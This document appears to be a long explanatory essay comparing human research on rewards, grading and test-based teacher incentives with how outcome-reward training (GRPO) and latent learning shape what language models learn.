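In another kind of puzzle, people use three jars to measure out an amount of water. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that this method solves, they get one that needs a different method. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) reports that, in a study by McGraw and McCullers, people who were paid found it harder to abandon the old method than people who weren't. This resembles Schwartz's finding, since a method that had been working got in the way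 of a better one.

Not all the evidence fits McGraw's distinction. Osborn Popp and colleagues found that incentives helped when people had a known procedure, as he would predict, but found no clear harm when people had to discover the rule. The people in Wieth's experiments, described earlier, solved more problems when they had an incentive. Reward may sometimes do harm when a task has no known procedure, but it evidently doesn't always do so.

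Eisenberger and Cameron reply that the harm some researchers found came from what they had rewarded. In the studies where repeated rewards reduced creativity or problem solving, they argue, people either received the reward whatever they did or earned it for very simple performance. Schwartz had written that reward seemed to produce only "stereotyped repetition of what works", but they think this happened because he had rewarded repetition.

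Their best evidence is an experiment by Eisenberger and Selbst (1994). Children saw random strings of letters. Some had to make six different words from each string, which called for a lot of varied thinking, while others had to make only one. Within each group, children received no money, a small amount or a large amount. All of them heard "correct" when they succeeded, so the payment gave them no extra information. The children then turned pages of empty circles into drawings, and the researchers scored a drawing as more original if fewer children had drawn the same thing.

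Compared with no payment, a small payment for making six words led children to produce more original drawings, while the same payment for making one word led to less original ones. A large payment had neither effect when the money was piled beside the child, but in a second experiment, a large payment kept out of sight had much the same effects as the small one. Eisenberger and Selbst attribute this difference to a conspicuous pile of money drawing attention away from the task and from what earns the reward.

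Eisenberger and Cameron also describe earlier research in which children with learning disabilities were rewarded for reading either accurately or quickly. Those rewarded for accuracy later produced more accurate drawings and stories, and those rewarded for speed later put stories together faster. This suggests that people learn a general lesson about what kind of effort is rewarded and apply it to unrewarded tasks.

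The reply refutes the claim that reward always makes people rigid. But it also supports an important part of Schwartz's case, because rewarding children for easy, one-answer work made them less original on a different task. Eisenberger and Cameron call such harm easily avoidable, but avoiding it requires designing a reward that people can earn only by thinking widely. Making an unusual drawing is also different from discovering a correct rule.

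### Losing interest is a different matter

Much of the argument over rewards concerns motivation. In a typical experiment, some people receive a reward for doing puzzles or drawing pictures, and then everyone gets free time to continue or do something else. If the rewarded people continue for less time than the others, researchers say the reward has reduced their intrinsic motivation, meaning their willingness to do the task for its own sake.

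Eisenberger and Cameron rely on a 1994 analysis by Cameron and Pierce that combined 96 studies. Praise increased the time people spent on the task afterwards by 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another). Expected tangible rewards, such as money and prizes, reduced it by 0.25. Among these rewards, only those given simply for taking part had a reliable effect, a reduction of 0.29. Rewards for finishing the task reduced the time by 0.12 and rewards for doing it well by 0.13, but neither reduction differed reliably from zero.

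Eisenberger and Cameron's conclusion that the danger is slight and easily avoided is too strong, because each of the two smaller figures rests on only eight studies. For rewards given for finishing a task, the plausible range runs from a reduction of 0.32 to an increase of 0.08, so the effect could be as large as the one for taking part. Deci and Ryan also object to the usual comparison for rewards that depend on doing well. People who receive such a reward also learn that they are good at the task, so the fair comparison is with people who learn this without a reward. Deci and Ryan report that, compared with that group, people given these rewards generally lose motivation.

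This dispute is about how long people keep working on a task and how much they enjoy it. A student can be sick of a puzzle and still understand it perfectly, so these experiments can't show that reward damages understanding. They are also a poor guide to language models, which don't have free time to spend on the tasks they like best.

### Reading for a grade

Grolnick and Ryan (1987), in *Autonomy in Children's Learning*, measured interest and understanding separately. Ninety-one fifth graders, aged about ten or eleven, read a text under one of three conditions. Some expected a graded test, others expected questions about the text but no grade, and the rest read it without being asked to learn it.

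The researchers then tested the children's recall of the facts (rote learning) and their grasp of the main ideas (conceptual learning). The two groups that had been asked to learn the text recalled more facts than the group that had not. But the children who expected a grade were less interested in the text and understood its main ideas less well than either of the other groups. They also felt more pressure, and when the researchers tested them again about eight days later, they had forgotten more of the facts.

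This is more direct evidence of harm to understanding than anything in the research on free time. A test of recall alone would have missed the harm, since the graded children did well on facts at first. Something about the grading caused it, rather than the request to learn, because the children who expected ungraded questions gained the extra facts without losing the ideas. Grolnick and Ryan think that grading took away the children's sense of learning by choice, but anxiety about failing could have had the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The children also weren't offered a prize, so the experiment is evidence about evaluation under pressure and only indirect evidence about reward.

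Deci and Ryan describe a related 1982 experiment with adults, in which Deci and colleagues asked people to teach others how to solve spatial puzzles. The researchers told some of the teachers that they were responsible for getting their students to perform to a high standard. These teachers talked about three times as much as the others, gave many more orders and supplied the solutions, while the other teachers offered hints and let their students experiment. Students of the pressured teachers assembled twice as many puzzles but solved only a fifth as many on their own, so judging the teaching by the number of finished puzzles would have favored the teachers whose students had learned less.

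## What happens to learning when schools are rewarded for test scores?

The teachers in Deci's experiment felt pressure to produce results only while it lasted. Some school systems apply such pressure for years by tying teachers' pay or jobs to their pupils' test scores. Of the human evidence, this comes closest to training a model at length on a narrow, checkable target. A teacher can raise scores by teaching the subject better or by concentrating on what the test contains, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

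### A teacher with two tasks

Economists have a standard model of how a bonus for one part of a job can harm work on another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate it with teachers who teach both basic skills, which exams measure, and higher-order thinking, which exams don't. The simplest version assumes that how burdensome teachers find their work depends only on their total effort, not on how they divide it between the two. It also assumes that teachers like working up to a point, so they put in some hours even on a fixed salary.

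Suppose a teacher is happiest working 40 hours a week, and working T hours costs her the equivalent of (T − 40)² dollars. On a fixed salary she works 40 hours and doesn't mind how she spends them. If the school asks for 20 hours on basic skills and 20 on reasoning, she agrees. Now the school adds a bonus worth $10 for every hour spent on basic skills. An hour on reasoning costs her just as much and pays nothing extra, so she drops reasoning altogether. She also works longer, until the next hour would cost as much as it pays:

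$$2(T-40)=10, \qquad T=45$$

The teacher now spends 45 hours on basic skills and none on reasoning. Even a one-cent bonus would have made her stop teaching reasoning, because she had no preference between the tasks without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if teaching is worthless without some work on reasoning, which the exam doesn't measure, the school's best option is a fixed salary, even if the exam measures basic skills perfectly.

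The result is less extreme if the teacher values both tasks. Say the next hour on either one gives her satisfaction worth $30, minus a dollar for each hour she already spends on it. With 40 hours and no bonus, she again spends 20 on each. With the $10 bonus, she spends 25 on basic skills and 15 on reasoning. If she could work as many hours as she liked at a cost of $10 each, the bonus would raise basic skills to 30 hours and leave reasoning at 20. The bonus takes time away from reasoning only when she can't easily add hours, much as incentives seemed to narrow attention only when attention was scarce.

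The tasks may also support each other. If preparing lessons on basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, a bonus for teaching basic skills increases both, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the school should then offer a larger bonus. Better reading may also help pupils learn more science in the same amount of time.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a trial in 100 low-scoring primary schools in rural Kenya. A Dutch charity chose 50 of them at random and offered their teachers prizes in 1998 and 1999. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. Schools could win for their average results in the government's district exams or for how much those results had improved. A pupil who missed an exam was given a very low score, so a school couldn't gain by keeping weak pupils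 away.

By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this lead came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Among those who sat them, scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The charity also gave its own English and mathematics exams, which did not count towards the prizes, and the effect on those scores was close to zero.

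The teachers' behaviour fits these results. They had been absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes did not change that. Teachers did not set more homework either, but headteachers reported more exam preparation sessions. The year after the prizes stopped, the schools no longer had a lead on the formula.

Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are too imprecise to establish a real difference between the two sets of exams. The government exams were almost all multiple choice, while the charity's second-year exams mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. Pupils may have partly learned how to take a multiple-choice test, since teachers in the preparation sessions told them never to leave a question unanswered. On the charity's English exam, pupils at the prize schools did relatively better on the hard multiple-choice questions than on the blanks. The prizes produced a narrow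 gain, but these pupils did no worse than others on anything the researchers measured.

### The same pupils on two tests

Researchers call it score inflation when test scores rise by more than the learning they are supposed to measure. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues looked for it in a large, poor American school district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another, and teachers felt that a lot depended on the results. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools. Scores are in school years and months, so an average American pupil would score 3.7 in the spring of third grade.

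| Year | Mathematics test | Did it count? | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New | Yes | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old | No | 3.8 |

Pupils were about half a year ahead on whichever test their teachers had got used to, and close to average on the other. Some of the drop in 1987 came from the new test comparing pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. Adjusting the old test in the same way would lower its 1990 score slightly, to 3.7, and widen the gap. The results don't show that pupils knew less mathematics in 1990 than in 1986, because preparation for the old test had probably raised the 1986 score.

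Lack of effort probably doesn't explain why pupils scored lower on a different test that didn't count. Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind and no consequences. The median pupil came out at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both the official test and the parallel form. Teachers also seem to have done more than drill the exact questions on the official form, because what pupils had learned carried over to new questions of the same kind, though less well to a different test.

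In reading, the evidence was mixed. Scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, but pupils who took both tests in 1990 did almost equally well on them. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the study identifies neither the district nor the tests, which makes it hard to check. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences of taking part. Glewwe and colleagues cite a similar finding from a later study by Koretz of a reward scheme in Kentucky, where scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test and by much less on another.

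### Chicago's high-stakes test

From the 1996–97 school year, Chicago required pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Schools where too few pupils reached the national norm in reading risked losing their staff. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) found that by 2000, scores were higher than earlier trends and the mix of pupils would have predicted, by about 0.3 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Other large cities in the region saw no such rise.

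Pupils also took an exam set by the state of Illinois, which had no direct consequences for them. Scores on it were already improving before the policy began and didn't improve any faster afterwards. Jacob (2005) limited this finding to the younger pupils when he published the study in a journal.

Jacob also compared pupils' answers to identical questions on the Iowa test before and after the policy. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as word problems and interpreting data. In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but they gained more on the last fifth of the test (6.7 points) than on the first fifth (3.6 points). This suggests that some of the improvement came from pupils trying harder to the end.

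Teachers seem to have moved some effort away from subjects that didn't count. Science and social studies scores rose, but mathematics and reading scores rose two to four times as much. There is less evidence that scores fell outright. In the schools that had been doing best, state exam scores dropped by about 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in mathematics, but few of Jacob's estimates for separate groups of schools were statistically significant when he used other Illinois cities as a comparison.

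In *High Stakes in Chicago*, a later article in Education Next, Jacob warned against reading too much into the comparison between the two exams. The state exam put more weight on problem solving, and pupils may have tried less hard on it once everyone was focused on the Iowa test. Over the whole decade, Chicago improved by roughly the same amount on both. He also argued that a narrow gain can be worth having, because a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something even if another test has few fractions in it.

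### Broader gains in India

The best evidence that test-based rewards can improve learning more widely comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial in 300 rural government primary schools. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on how much their own pupils' average scores in mathematics and language improved. In another 100, all the teachers shared a bonus based on the whole school's improvement. The other 100 received no bonus. The average payment was about 3% of a year's salary.

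After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards the bonus. The researchers attributed these additional gains to the improvement in mathematics and language. Once they adjusted for each pupil's improvement in those two subjects, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science or social studies scores. Teachers apparently did nothing special in science and social studies, but pupils with better language skills learned more in both.

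Coaching doesn't easily explain the gains. Pupils improved about as much on new questions as on ones that had appeared in earlier tests. They also improved about as much on conceptual questions, which presented a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way, as on standard textbook exercises. But the conceptual questions were part of the rewarded tests, so they are not an independent check. The trial had no unrewarded test of mathematics or language like the one in Kenya.

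### Why the results differ

Muralidharan and Sundararaman point to how little teaching took place before the bonus. Across India, a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds two units of learning and an hour of coaching for the test adds one. Teachers who taught well for 10 hours a week would add 20 units. If a bonus led them to coach for 30 hours instead, they would add 30 units, so pupils would learn more even though coaching is less useful per hour. If the teachers had started with 25 hours of good teaching, the same change would have cut learning from 50 units to 30.

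Chicago fits this to some extent. The weakest schools improved in problem solving and data analysis as well as in computation, while the strongest made little progress beyond the basics. But the weakest schools were also under the most pressure. Kenya's teachers had plenty of slack too, as observers found them missing from class 27% of the time. So although slack makes room for a broad gain, it evidently doesn't guarantee one.

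The design of the reward may matter as much. In Kenya, a pupil who missed an exam usually counted as 15 out of 100, when the average score was 38, so getting absent pupils to turn up was an easy way to improve a school's chance of winning. The prizes were also explicitly temporary and went only to the top schools. In India, once a school or class had passed a low threshold, every additional point of average improvement earned more money. Roughly 30% of the questions on India's test were conceptual, so preparing for it was closer to good teaching. India's shared bonus also raised scores, by 0.15 standard deviations against 0.28 for the individual bonus, so sharing the reward doesn't by itself explain the difference between the two countries.

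The two trials differed in all these ways at once, so nobody can say which difference was decisive. The researchers also measured breadth differently. In Kenya they tested the same subjects in another format, while in India they tested other subjects. A scheme could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Testing with something that never earned a reward

The studies in Kenya, the unnamed district and Chicago measured the rewarded skill with a separate test that carried no reward, a method that works equally well for language models. For example, a model rewarded for summing the primes below some number could be asked to find the one wrong entry in a list of primes. If developers choose training tasks with public tests in mind, as Sutskever suspects, those tests play the same role as the Iowa test in Chicago, and a good score on them needs to be confirmed with a test that wasn't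 a target of training.

A second test may be harder, so a lower score on it proves little. Koretz and colleagues wrote a second test with open-ended questions and first gave it to pupils in two other districts to find out how its scores compared with those on the official test. The starting model's scores on both tests provide the same comparison for a trained model.

Their parallel form is worth copying as well. A rewarded model might fail the second test because the questions are new or because they require a different kind of answer. New questions in the rewarded format would distinguish the two explanations. If the model does well on those but not on the list with the wrong entry, it has learned something tied to the format. Even then, if its score on the second test is the same as before training, that shows only that the gain didn't spread, as in Kenya, and the score would have to fall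 to show that the reward had done harm.

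## What does an outcome reward teach a network, and what does it leave untaught?

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, according to a formula. Unlike a teacher on a bonus, who decides how to spend her week, the network doesn't decide what to learn. Much of what an outcome reward can and can't teach it follows from the formula.

### One update, step by step

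Many developers use some version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose a model being trained with GRPO is asked to add up the primes below 20 and writes eight answers. Three reach the correct total, 77, and score 1, while the other five score 0.

The average score is 0.375. Subtracting it from each score gives +0.625 for an answer that passed and −0.375 for one that failed. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the eight scores, about 0.48, to get +1.29 and −0.77. Researchers call these numbers advantages.

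Training now changes the weights so that the tokens in passing answers become more likely and those in failing answers less likely, in proportion to the advantages. A safeguard called clipping discourages large changes at once. The updated model then answers another batch of problems, and the cycle repeats.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Rewarding an answer that reaches 77 by luck therefore also reinforces its mistakes, such as calling 15 a prime. Penalizing an answer that lists all eight primes correctly but adds them wrongly makes the correct list less likely. These errors in credit should mostly average out over many answers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effects of features correlated with the reward add up, while those of unrelated features cancel. Calling 15 a prime usually leads to the wrong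 total, so on balance it becomes rarer.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the reward part of the update is a single push, away from the failing answers and towards the passing ones. If k of G answers pass, its strength is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

With eight answers, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 when four pass and 0.33 when only one does. It is zero when all eight pass or all eight fail. Every answer's reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the rewards, and only the KL term, if there is one, still affects its training.

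This happens often. If each answer passes with probability p, the chance that all G get the same score is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) applied this to a model that passed only 2% of the time. With eight answers per problem, the model learned nothing from about 85% of its groups. The same would be true of a model that passed 98% of the time. Developers know about this waste, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists remedies such as drawing a replacement for a uniform group or predicting which problems to skip.

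Uniform groups can stop training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO to be safer learned nothing from 30 prompts, but did learn from 1,000. The paper's explanation is that each of the 30 prompts was repeated about 80 times and soon stopped producing a mix of safe and unsafe answers. This is plausible, but the paper did not report how many groups were uniform.

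An outcome reward can't correct an oversight that never lowers the model's score, which matters for the question of narrowing. Suppose a problem contains a contradictory detail, and the model always ignores it and gives the expected answer. Every answer passes and every advantage is zero, so further training on that problem won't make the model notice the contradiction.

### How much information a pass or fail carries

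A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. It provides less when the result is predictable. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, learning whether an answer passed provides 0.14 bits on average.

In pretraining, by contrast, every token is a target. If the model chooses among 131,072 possible tokens, each one can carry up to 17 bits, although the actual amount is much lower because real text is predictable. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that when answers run to thousands of tokens, a model takes in about a thousand times less information per token from RL than from supervised learning. In one of the company's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per answer, the whole run could supply at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

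If an RL run supplies so little information, a very small change to the model should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The smallest adapter learned from rewards as well as the full model did. Morris and colleagues used RL to raise a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on grade-school mathematics by training just 13 numbers. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

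Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more trainable parameters because a worked answer doesn't show which of its parts matter. The model therefore has to learn the wording and layout along with the method, whereas with a reward it only has to learn what separates success from failure. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case training the 13 parameters mostly made existing skills easier to use.

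A Stanford student project by Gernitis, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, gives a reason to be careful with this argument. It compared scoring the final answer, each step, and each token. If the amount of information in the scores determined how large an adapter the model needed, the denser scores should have required larger adapters. But the smallest adapter did about as well as full training with all three. Each run used only 1,600 answers, so even the densest scores may not have provided more information than the smallest adapter could hold. Still, adapter size is at best an indirect measure of how much a model has learned.

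RL nevertheless improves models quickly, sometimes within ten updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that the researcher who wrote it calls speculative, offers an explanation. Pretraining provides a lot of information, but very little of it concerns any particular task. The few bits in a reward all concern the rewarded task, so they can have a large effect on it, while performance on other tasks stays about the same or gets slightly worse. On this account, RL also needs a strong base model, because a few bits can redirect existing abilities but can't teach a language from scratch.

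The low information content therefore limits how much RL can add beyond the rewarded task, but it doesn't similarly limit the harm RL can do. Thirteen numbers were enough to change the result on at least 15 of every 100 problems, and 13 badly chosen numbers could presumably do as much damage.

### An illustrative example with three cues

A toy model, far simpler than a language model, illustrates how the reward affects individual pieces of information. The model receives three cues, A, C and D, each +1 or −1, and must answer +1 or −1. Cue A always agrees with the right answer. Cues C and D are unrelated to the right answer, so each agrees with it half the time by chance.

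The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. It then answers +1 with probability

$$\sigma(w\cdot x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

The weights start at 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for D, so the model already makes some use of A, is misled by C and ignores D. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the right answer is +1. (The other case is a mirror image.) When C happens to agree, the total is 1.5 and the model is right 82% of the time. When C disagrees, the total is 0.5 and it is right 62% of the time. The average reward is therefore 0.72. To find out how training will change a weight, we ask how fast the average reward rises as that weight increases, which is the gradient. A probability p responds to a change in the total at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.149 in the first case and 0.235 in the second. Increasing A's weight raises the total in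 both cases, and increasing C's weight raises it in one and lowers it in the other:

$$\text{A: }\frac{0.149+0.235}{2}\approx 0.192 \qquad \text{C: }\frac{0.149-0.235}{2}\approx -0.043$$

For D, the gains and losses cancel exactly.

| Cue | Starting weight | Gradient with a reward | Gradient when imitating the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always agrees) | 1 | +0.192 | +0.280 |
| C (unrelated, but in use) | 0.5 | −0.043 | −0.098 |
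| D (unrelated, not in use) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward strengthens the useful cue, weakens the interfering cue (C) and does not change the unused cue (D). If training continues in small steps until the model is right 95% of the time, the weight on C falls to about 0.12, while the weight on D stays at zero.

Losing something is easy to confuse with never having learned it. The model never learned to use D, but it is losing C, so it will get worse at any other task that depends on C and uses the same weight. A large network may respond to C differently in different situations, so it could stop using C here and still use it elsewhere. Only measurements of forgetting can show how often real models lose something this way.

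Some abilities may never be used during training. If D were missing from every training problem, its gradient would be zero and its weight, however large, would not change. This may help explain how a model such as Tülu 3 can keep its other abilities after RL on mathematics alone, although real networks share weights between tasks much more than the toy model does.

The last column of the table shows what happens if we train the model to imitate the right answer instead of rewarding it for getting there. The numbers are larger, but the pattern is the same, and D is still left out. The narrow target causes this omission, with or without a reward. Imitation teaches D only if the example answer includes it, for instance by stating the value of D before the final answer. Worked answers often include extra material like this, and ordinary text includes a great deal of it.

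The reward is also the same whether a right answer rests on a good reason or a coincidence. Any other cue that agreed with the right answer throughout training would get the same positive gradient as A, so a model can come to rely on a shortcut cue.

### Which explanations of human narrowing apply?

The human experiments suggested three ways rewards might narrow what people attend to and understand. An incentive might excite them and leave them with less attention to spare, it might change what they are trying to do, or it might lead them to repeat whatever worked.

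Someone promised a bonus can be excited about it while working, but RLVR has no counterpart to that excitement because the score comes after the model has finished its answer. A larger reward would make no difference either. If a pass earned 100 points instead of 1, GRPO would divide by a standard deviation 100 times as large, so the advantages would still be +1.29 and −0.77.

The teacher cut back on reasoning because she couldn't easily add hours to her week, and a network faces a partly similar limit. It performs the same calculations on each token of a prompt however large the reward, so it can't skim a question the way a hurried person might. The adapter experiments also suggest that RL rarely uses up the capacity of the weights. But developers usually cap the length of an answer, and a model that uses tokens to check whether a question makes sense has fewer left for solving it. Under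 a tight cap, training might discourage checks that rarely change the score.

The second explanation, a changed goal, fits better. People in Skalaban's first experiment remembered objects less well when they had a speed goal, which they could meet without thinking about what they had found. Similarly, cue D has no gradient because the reward doesn't depend on it, and making the reward depend on D would change that. But people with a speed goal still remembered many of the objects, though remembering them earned nothing. In RLVR, the reward changes the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and the model never has to predict the question, so it learns facts in the question only if they affect the answers.

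GRPO most closely resembles repetition of what worked, since it makes passing answers more likely and favours those that are already common. Suppose a model has two reliable methods for a problem, uses one 30% of the time and the other 10%, and otherwise fails. The first method appears three times as often among the sampled answers, so it receives about three times as much total reinforcement and its lead grows.

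Even so, the match with Schwartz's students is imperfect. They settled into fixed sequences when all 70 sequences earned the reward. GRPO would not push a model that already succeeded every time towards any sequence, because every advantage would be zero. The students also learned little by repeating a sequence that worked, whereas a model samples its answers at random and so, as long as it still sometimes fails, has failures to compare with its successes.

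### Latent learning in rats

Animals sometimes learn without being rewarded. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett reported that rats that had explored a maze with no food in it improved abruptly once he added food. They had evidently learned the layout while exploring. Edward Tolman developed this idea of latent learning and argued that animals form a map of their surroundings whether or not they are rewarded.

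In Tolman's best-known experiment, with Charles Honzik, one group of rats got food at the end of a maze from the start, one never did, and a third got it only after ten days. Ormrod (2008), a textbook author, explains that the third group must have been learning as much as the first during those ten days, although their behaviour didn't show it. Tolman concluded that reward affects whether an animal uses what it knows, rather than whether it learns.

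Other experiments are closer to the case of cue D. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran through a maze past food and water. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they headed for whichever they needed, so they had learned where the food and water were when that information was useless to them.

If networks learned this way, it would matter much less that an outcome reward leaves so much unmeasured. A model trained to use A would also learn D and could use it when a later task required it.

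### Do networks learn latently?

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a network to use material for one task mostly doesn't teach it to use that material for another. Suppose a network reads some material x, receives a task t and learns to produce the right response, f(x, t). The same material could also have served another task, t′, which the network has learned to do with other material. The paper claims that training on x with task t will not in general teach the network f(x, t′), even if it could do t′ with x in front of it and would have predicted that t′ was a likely question to ask.

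For example, let x be the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", and let t be the question of whom Plato taught. After training, Lampinen and colleagues expect the following results:

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

The network has learned the fact and can reverse it when the fact appears in its input, failing only when it must do so from memory. Earlier researchers found this weakness in language models and named it the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues treat it as one case of a more general failure of latent learning.

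They tested it on networks they had trained from scratch. The training material contained 20,000 invented facts, such as "X contains Y", and the reversed form of all but 200 of them. The networks could reverse a new fact given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 reversals missing from the training material.

In another test, the networks learned thousands of codebooks, each listing codes for 40 symbols. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition but never in a message written with it. The networks could recite those entries and could use them if the definition was in the prompt. But they again scored close to zero when they had to encode a message with those entries from memory.

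The maze test was modelled on Tolman's. Each maze contained 20 objects, and an artificial agent learned to find 15 of them on request. It passed the other five many times but never had to find them in that maze. After training, it could reach the 15 targets from new starting points, but it did much worse on the other five, and some of its successes on those came from wandering until it found them. The result was similar whether the agent learned by RL from images or by imitating the best routes in a text version of the maze.

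The maze result can't be due to the reward alone. The agents that learned by imitation had no reward, and the reversal and codebook networks were trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining. The agents that learned by RL were also trained to reconstruct everything they saw, so they had to process the unrewarded objects, yet they still couldn't find their way to them later. The claim is about what any network stores in its weights through this kind of training, including one trained by RL. It gives a reason to expect gaps in what a rewarded model learns, but no reason to expect larger gaps than other training on the same narrow task would leave.

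Lampinen and colleagues propose giving the network access to its past experience. Latent learning in rats depends partly on the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory for particular events. As a substitute for that memory, the researchers put a relevant episode from training into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. Networks trained with this help did very well on the reversals and codebooks. They also did better in the mazes, though still far from perfectly, perhaps because a long route is harder to work out than a single fact. Irrelevant episodes alone barely helped, so the benefit didn't come from a longer prompt.

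The researchers always supplied a relevant episode themselves, so the experiments show how much a network could gain from perfect recall. A practical system would have to find the right episode among millions. The network also needed practice using these episodes. When the training data contained no examples of a fact and its reversal side by side, scores on the missing reversals rose only to about 12%.

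Networks can sometimes infer facts they weren't taught without using retrieval. If every other bird in the training data has wings, a network can guess that eagles do too. Ordinary networks did fairly well on reversals when Lampinen and colleagues left such associations in their data, and worse when they reduced them. Some earlier studies also found that language models could combine facts from separate documents, though usually not very reliably. The boundary between what networks pick up and what they miss is still unclear.

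The networks had no trouble with latent information in the prompt. A model that can't answer a new question about something from its training may answer it easily when given the text. This failure therefore concerns what training stores, and it doesn't show that a model overlooks information it is reading.

### An unrewarded phase before the reward

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers first trained models on answers the models had generated, without checking whether they were right, and then began ordinary training with GRPO. They compared these models with others that had rewards throughout. The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

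| Starting model | Before training | After unrewarded phase only | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded phase, then rewards | Gain over rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 1.7 |
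| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 0.8 |

The unrewarded phase raised the average score in all six cases, but only by 0.4 to 3.1 points, and the comparison has weaknesses. Each figure is the model's best average at any point in training, which favours runs that fluctuated more. The paper lists 500 steps for each kind of training, so the models that went through two phases may have trained for longer in total. The average also gives short exams as much weight as long ones. About 2.5 of the 3.1 points gained by Qwen 1.5B came from five more correct answers on two competition exams with 30 and 40 questions.

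Xiong and colleagues also trained two models to operate phone and computer screens. The smaller model benefited clearly on some tasks, by up to 13.8 points on one measure, but on others both models did worse than with rewards throughout.

Even if the gains are real, they may have little to do with latent learning. When no answer earns a reward, every advantage is zero, and GRPO changes the model only through the KL term. Xiong and colleagues reasoned that all answers should count equally, so they set every advantage to 1, which reinforced everything the model wrote.

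Rewarding every answer equally should have no effect on average. Each update makes the sampled answer more likely and the others less likely, and these changes cancel out because the model samples each answer in proportion to its probability. But the paper's formula also divides the reward by the answer's length. On average, this is the same as giving each answer a reward of one divided by its number of tokens, so the formula favours short answers. That could help a model that tends to ramble past the 3,072-token limit without finishing, but the model would be learning from a reward for brevity rather than learning without reward.

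Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the unrewarded phase can't make a model worse on average. The proof assumes that a token is a better choice if the current model favours it more than the reference model does, which is close to assuming that the model is already improving. When the two models are identical, as they typically are at the start of training, the formula in the proof leaves the current model unchanged.

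The early gains also look too large to be new mathematical knowledge. Llama 8B went from 23% to 64% on grade-school problems without being told which of its answers were right. More likely, it got better at finishing its answers or putting them in a form the checker could read. An earlier study similarly found that a short RL run mostly improved formatting. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists other ways researchers have trained models without known answers, such as rewarding agreement with the majority of a model's own answers or even giving rewards at random. A gain from training without known answers is therefore not in itself a sign of latent learning.

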